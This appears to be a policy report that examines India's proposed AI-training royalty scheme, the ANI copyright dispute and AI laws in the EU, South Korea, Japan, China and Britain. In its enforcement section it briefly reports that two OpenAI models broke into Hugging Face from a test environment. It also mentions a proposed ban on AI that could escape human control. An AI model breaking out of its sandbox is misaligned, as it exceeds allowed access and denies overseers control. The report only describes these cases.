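The committee considered several alternatives, including voluntary licences and an exception that would let developers copy works for computer analysis without paying, according to AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface*. It rejected free training to preserve the incentive to create. Reddy (2026) notes in *Takshashila Policy Advisory* that the scheme also aims to help start-ups compete. A start-up cannot negotiate with thousands of publishers. Royalties would fall due only on commercial launch, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025), so a start-up would owe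 nothing while it was still experimenting.

Charging for past training has become harder to defend since July, because OpenAI can now object that a judge has provisionally found such training lawful. But charging only for new training would favour the companies that scraped the most before the law changed. A compromise would be to charge companies for old models only on the revenue those models earn after the law takes effect.

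### How much an author might receive

No rate exists yet, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a novelist has registered five books with the collecting body, and an AI company earns ₹1,000 crore (10 billion rupees) a year from its model.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Royalty at 1 per cent of revenue | ₹10 crore |
| Left after collection costs of 10 per cent | ₹9 crore |
| Share for written works (30 per cent) | ₹2.7 crore |
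| Payment per work, if 300,000 works share equally | ₹90 |
| Payment for the novelist's five books | ₹450 |
| Novelist's share if her publisher takes half | ₹225 |

If ten companies of this size paid, the novelist would receive ₹2,250 a year. A higher rate would help her, and so would a better rule for dividing the money. If a news agency registered a million articles and each counted as one work, the payment per work would fall from ₹90 to about ₹21. The agency would receive more than three-quarters of the money for written works, and the novelist's share from each company would fall from ₹225 to about ₹52. Counting words instead of works would favour her, because a novel can be 200 times as long as a short news report.

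Payments to foreign authors could further reduce an Indian author's share. International copyright treaties generally require India to treat foreign authors as it treats its own, and much of the English text that developers use comes from abroad.

### What publishers, musicians and film producers want

The Digital News Publishers Association, which supported ANI in court, argued that ChatGPT and a news site have the same ultimate purpose, to give the public accurate information. If so, OpenAI is copying articles to compete with the people who paid for them. According to the Delhi High Court, another intervener, on OpenAI's side, replied that ANI had produced no evidence of lost market share. That is a fair criticism of ANI's case, but ANI sells mainly to other news organisations. A newspaper that depends on visits to its website might be able to show more damage.

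Large publishers also have reason to dislike the DPIIT scheme, because they would have little bargaining power if they could not refuse to license their work. The American publisher News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. An Indian media group might hope for a smaller deal of this kind, but a poet who publishes with a small press in Assam could not, and a compulsory licence might be the only way for her to be paid.

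The Indian Music Industry, which represents record companies, objects that developers take music from unlawful sources. It relies on a 2012 addition to Section 52, which allows electronic storage for fair-dealing purposes but has a condition that excludes infringing copies. OpenAI says the condition applies only to computer programmes, and the grammar favours that reading. Even so, a record company that could prove a developer had used a pirate site might have a stronger case than ANI, which publishes its articles on an open website. In the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted training as fair use but did not extend this to a permanent library of pirated books.

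Songwriters and record companies have different interests. Since 2012 the Copyright Act has given songwriters a right to an equal share of many royalties, and they cannot sign that right away to a label. Parliament would need to make clear that the right also covers royalties for AI training, or the labels may keep most of the money.

In 2025 the Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, and the Producers Guild of India lobbied the committee against a broad exception for AI training. Producers make much of their money by selling exclusive rights, and they cannot sell exclusive rights to a work that every developer may use at a price the government sets. The condition of lawful access partly addresses this concern, since a producer can keep a film behind a subscription. It gives less protection to trailers and songs, which producers have to put online to promote the film.

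### What AI companies, NASSCOM and scholars object to

AI companies say they cannot negotiate with every copyright owner on the internet. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that the judge agreed it would be "economically unviable" to develop a model if training needed licences from many sources. This is a good argument against individual licences but a poor one against the DPIIT scheme, which would replace them all with a single licence.

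Their better argument is that a model learns patterns from books much as a person does, and novelists do not pay royalties for what they learn from other novels. Creators can reply that a novelist bought or borrowed those novels and will write perhaps a dozen of her own, whereas a model can produce thousands of competing texts in a day. Both points are reasonable, and choosing between them is more a question of policy than of how to interpret the word "research".

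NASSCOM, which had a representative on the DPIIT committee, formally dissented. It wanted developers to be free to train on material they had accessed lawfully unless the owner opted out. *AI and copyright*, an opinion article in Deccan Herald, supports a similar opt-out for public data, with commercial licences for private datasets. It also objects that the committee appears to have included neither copyright-holding creators nor AI developers.

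An opt-out would cost start-ups very little and would let a newspaper hold out for a better deal. It would work less well for individual creators, many of whom would not know they had to opt out. A songwriter can put a notice on her own website, but not on the dozens of other sites that copy her lyrics. An opt-out would also do little about models that developers have already trained.

Another objection is that the royalty is really a tax. Scaria, one of the court's two advisers, raises it in the title of an article, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (Scaria, 2026). If the royalty is a flat share of revenue, a company pays the same whether it trained on ten copyrighted novels or ten million, which does look like a tax. Defenders of the scheme can point to radio, where in 2010 India's Copyright Board set royalties for recorded music at 2 per cent of a station's net advertising revenue.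 But a radio station can list the songs it plays, while a developer usually can't tell which novels contributed to a particular answer.

In its *Comments on the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, the consumer group CUTS International warned of the risks of a one-size-fits-all scheme. For example, a tool that writes songs competes with songwriters much more directly than a tool that summarises medical records does, so charging both the same rate would be hard to justify. The government could set several rates, but companies would then argue over which one applied to them.

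### The overdue second paper

The second part of the committee's working paper was to cover works that AI produces, including whether anyone owns the copyright in them. The committee promised it by February 2026, within two months of the first part. The committee had still not prepared it by 4 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

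Since the payment scheme is in the first part, DPIIT could finish it without waiting for the second, but it would have to decide how to respond to the July ruling. The scheme offered developers protection from lawsuits in return for a royalty, and since the ruling, developers who expect to win in court have less reason to accept it. MeitY, a different ministry, has promised a separate consultation paper on AI regulation.

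### Whether payment needs a new law

Parliament would probably have to amend the Act to create the scheme, whichever way the ANI case ends. If the July ruling survives, developers can train on openly published articles for free, and the government cannot use rules to charge for something the Act allows. If ANI wins, copyright owners can refuse permission for training, and rules cannot take that right away.

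DPIIT has already tried to extend another compulsory licence without amending the law. In 2012 Parliament amended the Copyright Act to let radio and television broadcasters use music without permission if they paid a royalty. In a 2016 memorandum, the department, then under a different name, interpreted this licence as covering internet services too. The Bombay High Court rejected that reading in 2019, in a case about the music app Wynk, because the Act covered only radio and television.

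India could do all of this without a general AI law. The Copyright Act already provides for compulsory licences and collecting societies, so a short amending bill could add a licence for AI training. The bill could also require payment from anyone who sells an AI service in India, wherever they trained the model, which would avoid much of the argument about training on foreign servers.

A general AI law would be more useful for disclosure. Authors need to know what a developer trained on before they can claim a fair share, and someone testing a loan model for bias needs much the same information. Pardhi's bill would make developers disclose their data sources for all these purposes. The parliamentary committee's proposed law against "misuse" would be a poor place for a royalty scheme, because developers would owe the royalty even for ordinary, authorised training.

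## What AI laws in other countries show

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology wrote that several countries already had "stringent and binding laws" against the misuse of AI, but named none. The most likely candidates are the European Union, South Korea, Japan and China. All four have binding rules, but Japan's have no penalties, South Korea has suspended most of its fines, and the EU has postponed the strictest part of its law.

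| | European Union | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Broad statute with penalties | Broad statute that mixes promotion with modest penalties | Promotion law with light duties | Separate rules for separate harms |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,400) | None | Depends on the older statute that applies; 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for serious data offences |
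| In force in December 2026 | Bans, duties for general-purpose models, labels | All main duties, but few fines before 22 January 2027 at the earliest | The whole Act | Rules on algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and labels |
| Still to come | High-risk duties, in December 2027 and August 2028 | Normal enforcement | Nothing | Nothing under these rules |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime. High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and sorting job applications, are legal, but developers must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties would apply to the model that refused the nurse a loan, and probably to the system that cancelled food cards in Telangana.

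But an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, as the trade body Leaseurope notes. The Commission proposed the regulation in November 2025, four months before the Indian committee adopted its report.

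Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. Companies that make general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, though they got two more years for models already on sale. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine these companies or order them to withdraw a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Chatbots must also identify themselves as AI, and businesses must disclose deepfakes.

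The AI Act's ninth ban took effect on 2 December. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban applies to selling such a system as well as using it, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI or build it into their services, and it reaches companies abroad, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). As Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, explains, it regulates only three things:

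- High-impact AI, which includes loan screening and hiring. Companies must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible and provide human oversight.
- High-performance AI, meaning the very largest models. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life.
- Generative AI. Companies must tell users about it and label its output.

South Korea's AI law requires the largest foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country. According to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*, a company can be fined for not labelling its AI output, but a company that neglects its duties for high-impact AI is fined only if it then ignores an order to comply. The maximum fine is less than a twentieth of the already low maximum in Pardhi's bill.

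The science ministry has also put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. The law firm Shin & Kim says the pause also covers corrective orders.

Korean companies still complain that they cannot tell which systems count as high-impact, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was also unclear who owed which duties, and that victims had no proper way to seek redress when an AI system acted on its own and caused an accident (김, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 2026). So a general AI law can still leave it unclear who is responsible, which is the question Indian supporters want one to settle.

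### Japan

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion act in May 2025, and the act has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. It covers AI research, development and use in general and does not list risky uses. Most of its duties fall on the government, which must adopt a national AI plan and run a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister.

Businesses must cooperate with government policy. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. It cannot fine a company under the Act for ignoring that advice, though older laws on crime, copyright and personal data still apply.

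Japan's Act gives ministers a clear mandate to investigate, which India's AI Governance Guidelines do not. The two are otherwise similar, because both depend on companies' willingness to cooperate. Japan's law therefore resembles the approach MeitY was defending in March 2026 more than it does a "stringent" law.

### China

China has no general AI statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued a series of rules with other agencies:

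- Since March 2022, companies that recommend content by algorithm must let users switch off personalised recommendations.
- Since January 2023, deepfake tools must verify users' identities. A tool that edits faces or voices must also prompt its user to get the consent of the person shown or heard.
- Since August 2023, generative AI services for the public must use lawful training data and take steps against discrimination. Those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register.
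- Since September 2025, AI-made text, images, audio and video must carry labels, with further information in the file's metadata.

These rules mostly rely on penalties in older cybersecurity and personal data laws, and regulators can suspend a service. If the deepfake rules had applied to the company whose tool copied the young man's voice, it would have had to identify its customer. That could have helped the police find the scammer, though the prompt about consent probably wouldn't have stopped him.

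Like India's IT Rules, these Chinese rules were not passed by a legislature. If the committee's examples included China, China's example supports MeitY's use of rules at least as much as it supports a new Act.

### Which type the committee described

Laws "to prevent the misuse" of AI sound most like China's deepfake rules or the EU's new ban on sexual images. But the committee asked for "comprehensive legislation", which sounds like the European and Korean statutes that mainly regulate companies building or using AI for ordinary business. People who clone voices to commit fraud in France or South Korea still face general criminal law, much as they would in India.

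None of the four has a single comprehensive law against misuse. The committee's claim about foreign laws is therefore partly true, but those laws don't provide a model for the one it wanted. The Take It Down Act, which the United States passed in 2025, is closer to a law against "misuse", but it covers only one harm. It criminalizes publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

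### The chair's comparisons

Dubey made three claims about foreign laws when he opened the sitting of 5 January 2026, according to the minutes.

He cited Stanford University for the claim that the number of countries enacting AI laws had grown ninefold since 2016, "reaching over 21 percent of 75 nations by 2023". This seems to garble a finding in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which counted how often legislators in 75 countries mentioned AI. That count would include speeches against regulating it. Mentions rose 21.3 per cent from 2023 to 2024 and had increased ninefold since 2016. The 2024 edition counted laws and found that 32 of 128 countries had passed at least one mentioning AI between 2016 and 2023, though such laws do not necessarily restrict its misuse.

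He also said that the European Parliament had banned "voice activated toys that endangered children", which is nearly right. The AI Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability and cause serious harm, but ordinary talking toys are legal. The Parliament has given a toy that encourages dangerous behaviour as an example of a banned system.

Dubey's third claim was that the United States "had introduced AI legislation across all states, guided by its Action Plan". Legislators in all 50 states did introduce AI bills in 2025, but only about 38 states adopted any measures, and many of those were narrow. The claim about the Action Plan is wrong, because that federal plan, released in July 2025, discouraged states from regulating AI heavily. In December 2025, less than a month before Dubey spoke, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

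### What enforcement has achieved

The EU's record is short because its main powers to fine AI companies are four months old. National authorities will enforce most of the duties for high-risk AI systems. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their contact point, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026.

Reporting serious incidents is also a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高.

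The labelling duties seem to have changed what companies do. More than 180 organisations signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-made content, and Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). This is evidence that companies comply, which is easier to show than a fall in deception. India's rules exempt text, though Indian readers may benefit if companies use the same marks everywhere.

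China publishes larger enforcement numbers. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, regulators acted against about 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. These official counts don't measure how much harm the actions prevented, and the removed content may include legitimate criticism of the government.

The EU, Japan and India all had to respond in January 2026 when people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The EU's AI Act had no specific ban, so the Commission opened an investigation under its law on online platforms. Japan's government asked X to improve its safeguards. India's MeitY gave X 72 hours to report on what it had done and warned that the company could lose safe harbour. X restricted the feature that month, but so many governments were complaining that the change can't be attributed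 to any one of them. European legislators then had to amend the AI Act, the broadest AI statute, to add the ninth ban, even though this form of misuse was well known.

### Costs, delays and investment

Nobody can yet measure the full cost of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, because they have not taken effect. The best-known figures are forecasts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before the EU had settled the text of the law.

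| Forecast | Who paid or backs the work | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's impact assessment | The Commission, which proposed the law | €9,000–14,500 to comply and verify compliance for a high-risk system worth €170,000 |
| Center for Data Innovation | Its parent think tank takes money from large technology companies | €31 billion over five years, and almost 20% less investment in AI |

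Researchers who worked on the Commission's cost study objected that the centre had applied their highest cost estimates far too widely. But the Commission's figure may be too low for a small company with no compliance staff. Neither the centre's estimate nor the Commission's is a safe guide to what an Indian law would cost.

Surveys are a more reliable guide to how prepared companies are for a law than to what it costs them. In December 2025, a few weeks before the Basic Act took effect, Startup Alliance, a Korean industry-backed group, asked 101 AI start-ups about it. Only 2 per cent had a full plan for complying, which suggests the ministry had good reason for its grace period.

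Amazon Web Services (AWS) argues that differing national rules discourage investment in AI, and it has praised South Korea for starting with guidance instead of penalties (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). Its argument for common standards is reasonable, but it is the opinion of an interested party, not a measurement of how such rules affect investment.

Some AI products have reached Europe late. Apple held back its AI features from EU iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed competition law. Meta delayed its AI assistant until March 2025 after a dispute with the Irish data protection regulator. Neither company gave the AI Act as the reason, so India could see similar delays even without an AI law, once the DPDP Act's main duties begin in May 2027.

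The strongest measured evidence of harm from regulation also concerns data protection. The economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found that the EU's 2018 data protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to leave, and that launches of new apps fell by half. This is weak evidence about an AI law that puts few duties on low-risk products, because the data protection law applied to almost every app that handled personal data.

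According to Stanford's AI Index, whose sponsors have included Google and OpenAI, private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States, $4.5 billion in Britain and $1.2 billion in India. None of the three had a general national AI law. Not having one clearly doesn't guarantee high investment, but these totals can't show whether a law would have reduced it.

### How a British committee made its request

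Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, asked for an AI law in September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Witnesses included academics, campaigners, regulators, technology companies and the minister, whereas the Indian committee heard almost entirely from officials.

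The British committee first identified gaps in existing law. Most of that law applies only when someone uses an AI system, so developers can pass liability to customers who know less about the risks. Regulators can't test a system before release or stop a dangerous one from going on sale. People often don't know that AI helped make a decision about them, which makes the decision hard to challenge.

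Each proposal responds to one of these problems. The committee wants duties for developers, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, an obligation to disclose and explain the use of AI, and a single independent regulator. Low-risk uses such as shopping would face lighter rules. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports 20 formal recommendations among 59 numbered findings.

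The British request is also vague in places. The committee would ban "inappropriate use of profiling", a phrase whose meaning is unclear until a public consultation defines it. It would also prohibit very powerful AI that could escape human control, which goes far beyond what most of its evidence on discrimination and privacy supports. But a minister can at least tell from the report what the bill should contain.

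The Indian committee treated the existence of foreign AI laws as a reason for India to have one. The British committee thought the EU's Act might be a useful starting point for developers' duties, but its chair, Alex Sobel, said no country had an approach "that is fit for purpose" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

The British government did not respond to this detailed request by the 14 November deadline. Campaigners wrote to the prime minister three days later to complain, and Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, still described the response as missing. In July 2024, ministers had promised a law for the most powerful models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also added to the pressure on 18 November with *Guardrails for growth* (2026),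 which lists ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to stop a dangerous system.

### What carries over to India

India would struggle to staff a regulator for a law as broad as the EU's. Its Data Protection Board still had no members a year after it was formally established. Wealthier countries have also found staffing hard. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, and they told MPs that a lack of money and staff was a bigger obstacle than missing powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. India could start with sectors that already have capable regulators. The RBI, for example, could add duties like the EU's to its guidance on lenders' models.

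Indian courts have a backlog of more than 50 million cases, so a new right to sue would help few victims. Duties that a regulator can check in advance would be more useful. Those duties would have to be precise, because Indian judges can strike down vague limits on speech. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a similar Indian rule would be very unlikely to survive a challenge under Article 19.

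India's market gives it some leverage, because few AI companies would want to give up more than 900 million internet users, even if most of those users pay little or nothing. But large foreign companies have already built systems to comply with European rules, and could extend them to India fairly cheaply. A start-up in Bengaluru that sells only to Indian customers would have to build its own. If India copied the EU's duties in full, it could give foreign companies an advantage over domestic ones, unless it exempted small firms or gave them longer to comply.

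On 6 November, after the Basic Act had taken effect, South Korea's national AI committee decided to amend existing laws, including that Act, before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee does want separate legislation for defence and security, which the Basic Act leaves out. MeitY could cite the committee's preference as support for amending old statutes, while supporters of an AI law could reply that South Korea already has a general one to amend.

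The EU's ninth ban would be the easiest provision for India to adapt, because Parliament could add a similar offence to the IT Act without defining high-risk AI or creating a regulator. It would close the gap in Indian law on making sexual deepfakes of adults. The EU ban also applies to the companies that sell the tools.
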